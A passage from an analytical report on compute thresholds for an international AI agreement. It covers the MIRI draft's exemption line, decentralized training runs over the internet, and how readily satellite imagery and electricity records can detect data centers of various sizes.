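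MIRI responded by adding memory to the definition, so a cluster is now covered if its combined speed exceeds 16 H100-equivalents or its accelerator memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips, exceeds 1,280 gigabytes, the total for 16 H100s. Memory matters more for small groups of chips, because a group that can't hold much of a model has more difficulty contributing to its training. Scher and colleagues had originally argued that memory mattered less than speed, which may be right for a single large cluster.

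The amendment doesn't change the line for H100s, but it lowers it for chips that have a lot of memory for their speed. Nvidia's H200 is as fast as the H100 and has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the largest exempt holding falls from 16 chips to 9. The H20, Nvidia's slowed-down chip for China, has 96 gigabytes but only 15 percent of an H100's 16-bit speed, so its largest exempt holding in one place falls from 107 chips to 13. Chinese buyers own so many H20s that the amendment could add many small clusters to a Chinese declaration.

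The wording still needs work because MIRI's explanation refers to "high-bandwidth memory", a type found on data-center chips but not on gaming cards, while the amended definition uses the broader "accelerator memory". Fourteen of Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 workstation cards would cross the line under the broader term, but their memory wouldn't count under the narrower one.

MIRI says the amendment makes covert joint training more expensive and easier to detect, but that the agreement would still depend on whistleblowers and inspections to discover such training. Its description of the change as closing the loophole is therefore too strong.

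### How other proposals compare

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Miotti and colleagues, would require licenses for hardware above 10¹⁷ operations per second and prohibit anything above 10¹⁹. In *How to not build AGI*, part of *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre proposes that developers report models that use more than 10²⁵ operations in total or run at more than 10¹⁸ operations per second, with hard caps at 10²⁷ operations and 10²⁰ operations per second.

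Governments have usually set compute thresholds for models rather than hardware. California's legislature, for example, passed a bill that defined frontier models by the computation used to train them, but the governor vetoed it, as *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recounts. The US government set a threshold for hardware in October 2023, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told companies to report any cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second if it was in one data center and its internal network ran faster than 100 gigabits per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

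The table converts each threshold using the H100's 16-bit speed. The last column shows how long hardware exactly at the threshold, running at half its rated speed, would take to complete the largest training run the same proposal allows.

| Proposal | Line for hardware | H100-equivalents (16-bit) | Duty above the line | Time to reach the proposal's training ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, as amended | 253,440 TPP, or 1,280 GB of memory | 16 | Register, move to a monitored site | 2 years (8-bit) |
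| *A Narrow Path* | 10¹⁷ operations per second | About 100 | Obtain a license | About 630 years |
| Keep the Future Human | 10¹⁸ operations per second | About 1,000 | Report | About 63 years |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10²⁰ operations per second | About 100,000 | Report | No ban |

These conversions are approximate because most of the thresholds don't specify a bit length. The US order counted operations of any kind, so about 50,000 H100s running at 8 bits would have reached its threshold. Aguirre equates 10¹⁸ operations per second with about 1,000 H100s or about 100 B200s. But at 16 bits, 100 B200s are only as fast as about 230 H100s, and the two figures match only if the B200s use 4-bit numbers.

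Aguirre's number also differs from the others because it measures how fast a model runs, not the chips someone holds. A company that used 5,000 H100s to run fifty separate small models might owe no report on any of them. To use his threshold in a declaration, a verifier would first have to convert it into a rule about hardware.

The US order informed the government about the largest American projects. Its threshold, equivalent to 100,000 H100s costing about $3 billion, was much too high for an inventory. Scher and Thiergart thought the threshold would probably have to be lowered before such reports could help track the world's chips.

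The MIRI draft has the lowest hardware line of the four, but that line is loose relative to the training ban it protects. As the last column of the table shows, exempt hardware could reach the ban's threshold in two years, compared with decades or centuries under the other two proposals. The MIRI draft needs such a low line because its training ban is a thousand times lower than theirs.

### Is 16 too strict?

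One online critic of the draft argued that a threshold of 16 H100s was needlessly low. The largest training runs then used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which 16 H100s would need almost 2,000 years to match, far longer than any ban would last. Those runs had not caused a catastrophe, so the critic proposed a threshold at which an exempt cluster would take about 50 years to equal them, even if better algorithms made it ten times as efficient. This came to about 64 H100s.

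One of the drafters answered that the disagreement was mostly about the training limit. The critic had asked how long it would take to match the largest existing models, but the draft is meant to stop training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which is one five-hundredth of that size. The drafter also recommended calculating with 8-bit numbers, which alone would cut the critic's 64 to 32. Under the critic's 50-year standard, even one H100 would be too many for the draft's own training limit. The critic's argument therefore fails against the hardware line, but it would hold if the training limit were set too low.

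MIRI defends the training limit mainly on the grounds that nobody knows how much computation it takes to train a dangerous system. It therefore prefers to stay below the scale of existing leading models, some of which might already be close to dangerous abilities. The limit of 10²⁴ operations is a little under the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ that DeepSeek used for its R1 model. MIRI also expected one or two years to pass before an agreement took effect. Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by about a factor of three each year, so a run of 10²⁴ operations would by then match one of 3 to 9 × 10²⁴ at the time of writing. This is a reasonable argument for caution, but it doesn't establish that 10²⁴ is better than, for example, 10²⁵, where the same reasoning would put the hardware line at 160 H100s.

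Better algorithms would also weaken both positions. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the critic's tenfold allowance would last about two years. MIRI's line would do no better without the draft's ban on research into better algorithms. To give the same protection, it would have to fall from 16 H100-equivalents to about 5 after one year, fewer than 2 after two years, and less than one after three. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous on this path, and they regard monitoring them as morally undesirable. At the same rate, the fourfold difference between 16 and 64 amounts to about fifteen months of progress, so whether the research ban works matters more than which number negotiators choose.

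Another reader, responding to MIRI's explanation of its limits, objected that a plan should rest on what governments can enforce. If someone could build superintelligence with 10²⁰ operations, about 27 hours' work for one H100, no government could prevent it by counting chips, so the plan could not depend on chip counts.

The objection rightly warns against relying on a line of 16 as though inspectors could police it. It is a weaker argument for raising the line, because the line also determines what counts as a violation. If the line were 1,000, an inspector who found 200 unlisted H100s in a warehouse would have no grounds for complaint. With a line of 16, the government would have to explain them. Honest owners would also report themselves, which would leave fewer holdings to search for. The burden on those owners would be much easier to justify if small clusters only had to register and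 could stay where they were.

### Starting with the largest sites

Scher and colleagues also sketch a staged version in which the threshold starts high and falls. Data centers with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents would be declared and brought under monitoring in the first 10 days, those with more than 10,000 in the next 30 days, and smaller ones after that. This would give intelligence services time to improve their search methods, and governments time to write to small owners and process their answers. The first two stages would probably cover most of the world's data-center computing power, since the biggest owners keep much of theirs in very large sites.

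A staged declaration gives a government that intends to cheat more time to hide chips, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. They point out that earlier treaties also adapted to the limits of verification. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect, but the United States and the Soviet Union then went on testing underground for more than 25 years. A staged declaration could similarly stall at 1,000 or 10,000 H100-equivalents if the parties found the next step too difficult, so the agreement would need to fix the dates of all the stages in advance. Governments could also secure manufacturers' and dealers' sales records on the first day, before small clusters must be declared, so that inspectors could later check whether chips had disappeared in the meantime.

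## Can scattered machines train one large model together?

An exclusion threshold is safe only if the owners of exempt machines can't pool them over the internet to train one large model. Several groups have now publicly trained models over the internet, although engineers long assumed that connections were much too slow. The largest run used nearly half of the 10²⁴ operations at which the draft by Scher and colleagues would ban training, and each of its servers only slightly exceeded the draft's exclusion threshold. Runs that relied on gaming cards have been much smaller.

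Decentralized training means training one model on machines in many places linked by ordinary internet connections. Kryś, Sharma and Egan argue in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) that policymakers often confuse it with a single company running one job across its own distant data centers, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. The two use similar methods, but a company with several large data centers is easy to find.

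### Why slow links looked like a barrier

Developers normally train a large model by giving a copy of it to each of many groups of chips. Each group processes a different batch of text and calculates how the parameters should change. The groups average these proposed changes, called gradients, before starting the next batch, so that all the copies stay identical. A gradient contains one number for every parameter, so it is as large as the model.

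In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), Epoch AI calculates what this would involve for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, in batches of 63 million, so it needed about 235,000 updates. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second. Sending and receiving one full set of 32-bit gradients at that speed takes more than a week:

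2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days

For 235,000 updates, the transfers alone would take about 5,000 years.

Delay is a separate problem from speed. The Epoch AI researcher Ege Erdil explained in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that every transfer has a fixed delay, which grows with distance and the number of connections along the way. Chips in ordinary training synchronize several times a second, so these delays add up. Erdil thought training a frontier model across a network of ordinary computers was almost impossible.

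Ordinary training software also stops when one machine drops out. This happens often even in data centers. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days. Home computers would be far less reliable, since their owners can switch them off at any time.

### How researchers got around it

The biggest reduction in traffic came from synchronizing less often. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication. Each participant trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others, then sends the total change since the last synchronization. The participants average these changes, update the shared model and start again from it. According to Epoch AI, DiLoCo was run with up to 500 steps between synchronizations with only a small loss of quality, which cuts the traffic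 500-fold. For DeepSeek-V3, that would reduce 5,000 years to about ten. Delay also matters much less, since a tenth of a second is negligible when machines synchronize every half hour.

Participants can also compress what they send. Using 4 bits for each number instead of 32 would shorten the ten years to a little over one. A newer method called SparseLoCo sends only the largest 64 of every 4,096 values. Each takes 14 bits, 2 for the value and 12 for its position, so the data shrinks by a factor of:

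(4,096 ÷ 64) × (32 ÷ 14) ≈ 146

Participants keep the values they didn't send and add them to later updates, so the information arrives late instead of disappearing. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) describes a way to send updates while the chips keep computing, but its experiments used only two and four copies of a model.

These methods still require every participant to hold a whole copy of the model. At 16 bits per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 takes up about 1,340 gigabytes, while an RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory. Small cards can take part if the model itself is split among them. Each machine holds a few layers, processes a small batch and passes the result to the machine holding the next layers. Corrections then travel back along the same route.

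Machines that split a model have to exchange data for every small batch, which would normally be too much for a home connection. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) work at Pluralis, a company that organizes training runs open to the public. In *Agora*, they calculate that a single handover in their 8.6-billion-parameter model would be 671 megabits, which would take more than three seconds on a 200-megabit-per-second connection. They therefore designed the model so that each layer's results need only about a hundredth as many numbers.

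Splitting a model across machines becomes easier as the model grows. Doubling the width of a layer doubles the data each machine must send but quadruples the calculations it does between transfers. Machines training a larger model therefore spend a smaller share of their time waiting for the network, as long as each has enough memory for its part.

### What the public runs have achieved

The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on up to 14 servers on different continents, each with eight H100s. The servers trained independently for about 38 minutes at a time, then synchronized for about 8 minutes. The run took about 6 × 10²² operations. Epoch AI rates the model about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a small Chinese model that used a similar amount of computing power. Each of the 14 servers had half the computing power that would require registration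 under the MIRI draft.

Covenant-72B is seven times larger, and anyone with the right hardware could help train it. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 70 participants contributed over the run, with no more than 20 at a time. They trained the model on 1.1 trillion tokens, which took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, the model scored 67.1 percent, compared with 65.6 percent for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a conventional data center. It did worse than Llama 2 on several tests of common sense. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't controlled. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, so matching it is a modest achievement by 2026 standards.

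No gaming cards took part. Each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-center chips. The connections may also have been faster than home broadband. Lidin and colleagues report 70 seconds of communication per round, with downloads limited to 500 megabits per second. But each participant had to download 19 compressed updates of about 2 gigabytes each, which would take about ten minutes at that speed. The reported time fits much better if the limit was 500 megabytes per second, which is eight times faster. At 500 megabits per second, the chips would have been idle about a third of the time instead of a twentieth.

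The best evidence about gaming cards comes from Pluralis-8B, which Avraham and colleagues trained over 40 days, from May 14 to June 23, 2026. They excluded most data-center chips to test whether small cards could train the model. Of the 330 machines that contributed, 55 percent had an RTX 4090 or RTX 5090, and the rest had workstation cards or the L40S, a lower-grade data-center card. The run processed 500 billion tokens and performed 3.1 × 10²² operations. Its training error stayed close to that of a reference run on a conventional cluster, even though machines joined 669 times and left 607 times.

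The run was small and depended heavily on its organizer. Pluralis admitted about 60 outside machines at a time and ran about 40 of its own. Its machines handled the first and last parts of the model, which accounted for 30 percent of the pooled speed, and it kept four more machines in each of the five middle parts. Together, all the machines had the rated speed of only about 40 H100s at 16 bits.

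According to Pluralis' *What is Agora?*, the company has since trained another model, Pluralis-13B, on 62 billion tokens in September 2026 to test new software. Its first public run, in 2025, attracted more than 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs but processed only 37 billion tokens.

The table compares these runs with a frontier run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about the size of the largest run in 2025. The figures for Covenant-72B, Pluralis-13B and Node0 are estimates from the rule of six.

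| Run | Hardware | Parameters | Operations | Share of a 2025 frontier run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Up to 14 servers with 8 H100s | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | 1/8,000 |
| Node0-7.5B (2025) | Consumer-grade GPUs | 7.5 billion | 1.6 × 10²¹ | 1/300,000 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | Up to 20 servers with at least 8 B200s | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1/1,000 |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | About 100 gaming, workstation and L40S cards | 8.6 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | 1/16,000 |
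| Pluralis-13B (2026) | Home and rented machines | 13 billion | 5 × 10²¹ | 1/100,000 |

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in frontier runs grows fivefold a year. At that rate the largest run would use 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations or more by late 2026, so the shares would now be at least five times smaller. Scattered projects also use less compute than open projects that have a data center. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a run on donated chips that should need about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times as many as Covenant-72B.

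However, if an agreement sets limits far below the frontier, the runs should be compared with those limits instead. Three of the five runs exceed the 10²² operations at which the MIRI draft would require supervision.

### What spreading out costs

Chips spend more time waiting when training is spread across scattered machines. In the Pluralis-8B run, the cards achieved about 24 percent of their rated speed. For each unit of rated speed, the run processed 63 percent as many tokens as a conventional H100 cluster.

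The model also learns less from each operation. Copies that train separately drift apart, and averaging them loses some of what each has learned. Epoch AI estimates that going from one participant to eight is like losing a third of the training computation, so a developer would need about 1.5 times as much to get the same result. If every further eightfold increase in participants multiplied the computation needed by another 1.5, 10,000 participants would need about six times as much as one.

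Epoch calls this extrapolation naive, and the experiments behind it are small. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) reports training models of up to 2.4 billion parameters with one, two, four and eight copies, and models of 4 and 10 billion parameters with no more than four. Extrapolating to 10,000 copies therefore goes more than a thousand times beyond the largest number tested.

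For large models, the penalty could be smaller than Epoch's figure. With eight copies, error was 3.9 percent higher than in ordinary training for a model with 35 million parameters, but only 1.1 percent higher for one with 2.4 billion. By the formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to relate error to model size, the 1.1 percent gap is equivalent to about a quarter more computation, rather than half. But nobody knows whether the trend continues smoothly or gets abruptly worse as copies are added. In the Pluralis-8B run, the last part of the model was the bottleneck, but Avraham and colleagues stopped at 16 copies of it because they expected more copies to drift apart and slow the learning.

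Charles and colleagues also simulated the connection speeds needed to train large models. To keep chips busy half the time while training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, ordinary training needs 324 gigabits per second, while DiLoCo with 300 steps between synchronizations needs 1.7 gigabits per second. Many offices and universities could manage the lower speed, but it is still 28 times the typical home upload speed. Heavier compression could close much of that gap, though nobody has tested it at this size.

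### How much computing power could volunteers gather?

Epoch AI thinks bandwidth is unlikely to be the limit and that the harder problem is getting enough chips. It used two existing networks to estimate how many chips a project might attract.

Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates how proteins move, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. Over 100 days, that would be about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, similar to the amount used to train GPT-4 and Llama 3. Kryś and colleagues warn that protein simulation and AI training are very different work, so Folding@home's speed doesn't translate directly to training. Volunteers' computers can work on separate pieces of a simulation without waiting for each other, which makes a large network much easier to run.

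The number of volunteers may be more informative than the speed of their GPUs. Folding@home had about 280,000 GPUs, each averaging about 8 trillion operations per second on the project's simulations. An RTX 4090 can do about 331 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit format used in training. The same number of volunteers with current cards would have far more computing power for AI than Epoch's figure implies.

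The other comparison is with Bitcoin, whose network of mining machines is worth about $30 billion. Bitcoin mining chips can't train AI models, but Epoch estimates that the same money would pay for an AI data center of about one gigawatt, which could perform a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations. Miners buy their machines because the network pays them, and Covenant-72B similarly rewarded its contributors through a blockchain.

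From these comparisons, Epoch concluded in December 2025 that decentralized networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold. The largest decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years, around the middle of 2031. Epoch thought they were unlikely to gather that many chips this decade.

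Developments in 2026 support that judgment more than the trend. The largest runs Epoch knew of in 2025 used up to 6 × 10²³ operations, so 20-fold growth would have produced a run of about 10²⁵ by now. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of that. Epoch may also have overestimated its starting point. It put the network behind Covenant-72B at 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, about one 300th of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta. But the batch sizes and round times that Lidin and colleagues report imply an average of only about 7 × 10¹⁶, less than one 4,000th of Fairwater's rate.

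### A hundred thousand gaming cards

Suppose someone did persuade the owners of 100,000 RTX 4090s to train one model for a year, with the cards achieving 30 percent of their rated 16-bit speed. A year has 31.5 million seconds:

100,000 × 331 trillion × 0.3 × 31.5 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations

With Epoch's sixfold penalty, the run would be equivalent to about 5 × 10²⁵ operations of ordinary training, or a tenth of a 2025 frontier run. Without the penalty, it would be about 60 percent of one. Even with the penalty, it would pass 10²⁴ operations within a week. The cards would make up less than 1 percent of the computing power of the world's gaming cards.

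Thirty percent is somewhat optimistic, since Pluralis achieved 24 percent with about 100 cards. The calculation also assumes that the cards run day and night. If the average owner offered eight hours a day, the organizer would need 300,000 owners.

Aarne and Petrie (2025) think that training frontier models across home computers is unlikely ever to be feasible. Their paper, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, proposes security devices that would let the owners of AI chips prove how they use them. Because they doubt that home computers could train frontier models, they think consumer GPUs could probably stay outside the scheme. They accept that malicious actors could still get small amounts of unregistered computing power, but they don't expect this to undermine control of the most powerful models.

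Recent runs have weakened the argument that connections are too slow for scattered machines to train a large model together. Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B both trained successfully over the internet, and the handover problem shrinks as models get larger. Erdil's objection about delay also looks less serious now that machines can work for many minutes between synchronizations.

Memory is a better reason for doubt. Pluralis-8B had about 1.2 billion parameters on each card. At that rate, one copy of DeepSeek-V3 would occupy about 550 gaming cards, and 100,000 cards would hold about 180 copies. That is nine times as many copies as Covenant-72B synchronized, although Epoch's formula would put the penalty at about three instead of six. But Pluralis' system divides a model only between layers, and DeepSeek-V3 has 61. A single layer would need about 22 gigabytes just for its parameters, which would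 nearly fill an RTX 4090 and leave little memory for the training computation. Frontier training on gaming cards would therefore need a finer way of splitting models than anyone has shown to work at this scale. Most gaming cards have less memory than that, and Pluralis turned away anything below 24 gigabytes.

It is also unclear how many home computers have taken part so far. Pluralis required 80 gigabytes of ordinary system memory, and the median contributor had 504, far more than a gaming PC has. Many of the machines were probably servers with gaming cards, and Pluralis confirms that its runs include machines from cloud companies and small rental firms. Only 612 internet addresses tried to join Pluralis-8B. The run showed that gaming cards can train a model over the internet, but it did not show that tens of thousands of gamers would volunteer theirs.

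Aarne and Petrie are therefore probably right about the frontier for the next several years, though the evidence doesn't support "ever". Their argument offers little reassurance for an agreement with limits as low as MIRI's, because at the rate Pluralis achieved, about 350 cards would reach 10²⁴ operations in a year.

### Where pooling is easier

Developers also improve finished models with further training, and some of this work suits scattered machines better. In reinforcement learning, many machines use the model to produce answers, a program scores them, and a smaller group of machines adjusts the parameters. The machines producing answers rarely have to wait, because they can use a version of the model that is a few steps out of date. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 this way, using more than 800 machines to improve an existing model with 32 billion parameters. Producing answers took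 about four times as much computing power as adjusting the parameters. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, but they couldn't tell whether decentralization was the cause.

Fine-tuning, which adapts a published model to a particular use with extra data, is becoming practical too. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) reports fine-tuning published models on consumer GPUs over slow connections more than 40 times faster than without compression, with no loss of quality. Scattered owners can therefore start from a model that someone else trained with far more computing power. The MIRI draft limits such further training to 10²³ operations, which a few dozen gaming cards could reach in a year at Pluralis' rate.

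Small clusters of data-center chips look like a more serious gap than gaming cards. They have more memory and better connections, and the strongest results so far come from eight-chip servers. If a thousand companies each pooled one exempt server of eight H100s and ran it at 30 percent of its rated speed for a year, they would perform about 7 × 10²⁵ operations. Epoch's formula for 1,000 participants reduces the useful total by a factor of about four, to 2 × 10²⁵. That is 20 times the level at which the draft's ban applies, using less than a tenth as many chips as the gaming example.

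The compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that fears about decentralized training were overstated, because only about a dozen companies own enough computing power for frontier models, however they spread it out. This is a good argument about frontier companies, but it is less reassuring about a government that can direct its own universities and firms.

Governments already have peaceful reasons to learn how to combine their sites. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026), a RAND report, finds that Europe had about 123,000 H100-equivalents operating at the start of 2026, compared with 1.4 million in the United States, and that each of its clusters is too small for frontier training. It recommends preparing the electricity and fiber networks so that Europe could use its clusters together. The methods are still improving. *Decoupled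 DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a new version of DiLoCo from Google DeepMind that needs less bandwidth between distant data centers and copes better with failing hardware.

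## At what size do physical searches stop finding clusters?

Someone searching from outside can probably find a cluster of 10,000 H100s and probably can't find one of 1,000. Koopmanschap and Barten reach this conclusion in their July 2026 analysis, but their evidence for the dividing line is thin. Electricity companies have found much smaller sites, but only in their own countries and usually because somebody was stealing power.

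The physical signs of a cluster depend mostly on how much power it uses. Koopmanschap and Barten's rule of thumb is 1 kilowatt per H100, though Nvidia rates a server with eight H100s at up to 10.2 kilowatts, or nearly 1.3 per chip. Newer chips do more computing with each kilowatt. Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* estimates that one site runs the equivalent of 20,000 H100s, measured by 8-bit performance, on 16 megawatts, or 0.8 kilowatts each. Searchers look for signs of heat and electricity use, so as chips improve, a site that looks the same from outside will hold more computing power.

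### From 100 megawatts to 10

A facility with 100,000 H100s draws about 100 megawatts, as much as a city of 100,000 people. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its catalog of AI data centers, cooling units with large fans, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation together distinguish such a site from a warehouse or factory in a satellite image.

Analysts can estimate a site's size from above. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts Google's data center in Omaha at 199,000 H100-equivalents (8-bit). Analysts counted seven cooling towers at one building there, measured the fans and calculated a cooling capacity of 210 megawatts. A permit document gave almost exactly the same figure. At other sites, estimates have ranged from 77 to 118 percent of the reference value.

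Epoch usually learns about a site from news or a company announcement before it looks for the buildings. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, its analysts searched the county for freshly cleared land and recognized buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. On December 3, 2026, Epoch estimated that its catalog covered 46 percent of the world's working AI computing power, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent. Epoch concentrates on the largest sites and says the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount.

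Aircraft provide sharper pictures and can show whether a site is running. In July 2026 the monitoring company SynMax flew a drone over a new 100-megawatt data hall in Oklahoma. A trade database listed the hall as under construction until the end of the month, but SynMax's *Muskogee's First Data Hall Is Already Live* (2026) reports that it was already operating. SynMax sells this kind of information, so it has an interest in showing that satellites aren't enough. Aircraft need permission to fly over a site, which a rival government can refuse.

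A facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and could fit into a building of 2,000 square meters, smaller than a typical warehouse. At that size, the cooling plant is the best clue. Koopmanschap and Barten note that 43 percent of US commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so a row of tall towers beside a small building is unusual.

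According to Epoch, Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Twenty thousand Trainium2 chips would match the 8-bit computing performance of about 13,000 H100s. Epoch expects the design to become less practical as chips produce more heat.

Heat may help searchers find data centers. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a working data center may stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because its chips and cooling run continuously. They also warn that satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other kinds, so a search would produce a list of candidate sites that inspectors would have to look inside.

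Electricity records have the same weakness at this size. A 10-megawatt load that hardly varies between day and night stands out to an electricity company, but smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10,300 megawatts.

### The test behind the 10-megawatt line

The best direct evidence comes from the researcher Joshua Clymer's satellite-image program, which failed to identify the half-megawatt university cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the program recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The other three it missed had capacities of 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

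Four misses are reasonable evidence that the program does badly on small sites. If it had an even chance of recognizing each one, it would miss all four only about 6 percent of the time. With a one-in-three chance, it would miss all four about 20 percent of the time. The sample contained no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program's size limit could be anywhere from roughly 3,000 to 10,000 H100s.

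Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how often the program mistakes other buildings for data centers, which matters just as much when searching a whole country. The United States has nearly 6 million commercial buildings. If the program wrongly flagged one in a thousand, analysts would have nearly 6,000 false leads to check.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100s depends on this single open-source study, so a better-equipped searcher might be able to find smaller sites. They also assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. They think even a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s could escape notice if someone were hiding it.

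### Below 10 megawatts

A cluster of 1,000 H100s draws about 1 megawatt and has no cooling towers, which are economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts. Manufacturers' standard designs for this size use air-cooled chillers, long boxes on the roof or beside the building. Supermarkets, hospitals, hotels and offices use the same equipment. About 3 percent of US commercial buildings, or close to 180,000, have central chillers. A steady load of 1 megawatt is also normal for a large hospital or a cold-storage warehouse.

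A facility with 100 H100s fits in a 12-meter container, and the outdoor part of its cooling looks like ordinary commercial air conditioning. About 43 percent of US commercial buildings have similar units. Even the best thermal images wouldn't help much. DataCentreNews UK reports that the satellite company SatVu offers a resolution of 3.5 meters, at which a container would cover two or three pixels. The facility's 100-kilowatt load wouldn't stand out among those of millions of medium-sized business customers.

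Koopmanschap and Barten stop at 100 H100-equivalents, but the MIRI draft would require registration of clusters just above 16. Two eight-chip H100 servers draw about 20 kilowatts, roughly the average use of 20 American homes, and fill less than half of a standard server rack. A single server with eight B200s exceeds the draft's threshold and draws about 14 kilowatts. Neither a picture of the building nor its electricity bill would give a searcher any reason to visit.

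MIRI assessed the same range of sizes in the notes to its draft on the If Anyone Builds It website. The table lists its judgments next to the physical signs.

| H100s | Power | Visible from above | In electricity records | MIRI's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Cooling plant, generators, substation | As much as a city of 100,000 people | Easy to find |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers beside a small building | Steady load, like a paper mill's | Likely relatively easy |
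| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like a supermarket's | Steady load, like a hospital's | Unclear |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Like millions of other businesses | Possibly quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | 20 kW | Nothing | Nothing unusual | Likely to be challenging |

The two assessments differ most at 1,000, where Koopmanschap and Barten think physical signs no longer work and MIRI is undecided. MIRI also considers other tools, including reporting laws and sales records. Its scale is a judgment and cites no test, so its agreement with Koopmanschap and Barten about larger sites adds little evidence.

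### How many buildings a searcher would have to check

The number of similar buildings also grows as the size falls. In *Compute at Scale*, Pilz and Heim (2023) estimated with 70 percent confidence in each range that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. They gave no figure for 1 megawatt, so Koopmanschap and Barten can say only that the number above that size is between about 1,325 and 30,000.

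The count of small sites is especially rough. Pilz and Heim compared it with lists of colocation centers, whose operators rent space to many customers. One list had about 2,200 centers and another had more than 8,500. If colocation makes up 40 percent of all data centers, the lists imply totals of 5,500 and about 21,000. Pilz and Heim also expected to have missed many centers in China and many small ones that companies run for themselves. The industry has no agreed definition of a data center, and some people use the term for a single office room with a dozen servers.

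A newer count falls within the same range. The market research firm 451 Research's database lists more than 13,000 facilities, according to Princeton librarian Bobray Bordelon in June 2026. The number of facilities above 10 megawatts has surely grown since 2023, because companies have built many AI data centers.

These figures cover only buildings already identified as data centers. A team of analysts could use commercial satellite images to examine all of the thousand or so large sites. If the search extended down to 100 kilowatts, they would have to check tens of thousands of known sites, most without AI chips, plus an unknown number of server rooms in ordinary buildings.

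### What campaigns against cryptocurrency miners found

Several governments have searched for scattered Bitcoin mines by looking at electricity use. A mine's specialized machines run day and night, so like an AI cluster, it draws steady power and gives off heat.

Kazakhstan began with large sites. In February 2022, teams of energy officials, regulators and police found 13 illegal mines with a combined load of 202 megawatts, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Kazakhstan government shuts down 13 illegal Bitcoin mines*. They averaged over 15 megawatts, large enough that Koopmanschap and Barten would expect physical signs to reveal them. CryptoPotato's *Kazakhstan Shuts Down 106 Crypto Mining Farms* reports that a minister had estimated illegal mining's power use at more than 1 gigawatt. By that estimate, the 13 sites accounted for at most about a fifth of the total.

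Another 106 mines in Kazakhstan had stopped by mid-March, 55 of them voluntarily, so about as many closed under the threat of inspection as were closed by inspectors. Investigators also found that the former president's brother and the chairman of a power company were involved in mining, according to CoinDesk's *Kazakhstan Crackdown Forces 106 More Crypto Mines to Close* (2022). A foreign verifier relying on a country's own search would have to worry that people with such connections could influence it.

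Malaysia has found much smaller sites. The national electricity company, Tenaga Nasional, uncovered 13,827 premises that used power illegally for cryptocurrency mining between 2020 and August 2025, according to Malay Mail's *Energy Ministry* (2025). The Block's *Malaysia uncovers $1 billion in power theft losses from illegal crypto mining* (2025) describes how the company monitors smart meters and keeps a database of suspect premises. *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026) reports that police seized 75,578 machines and made 629 arrests in 3,049 raids from 2022 to May 2026.

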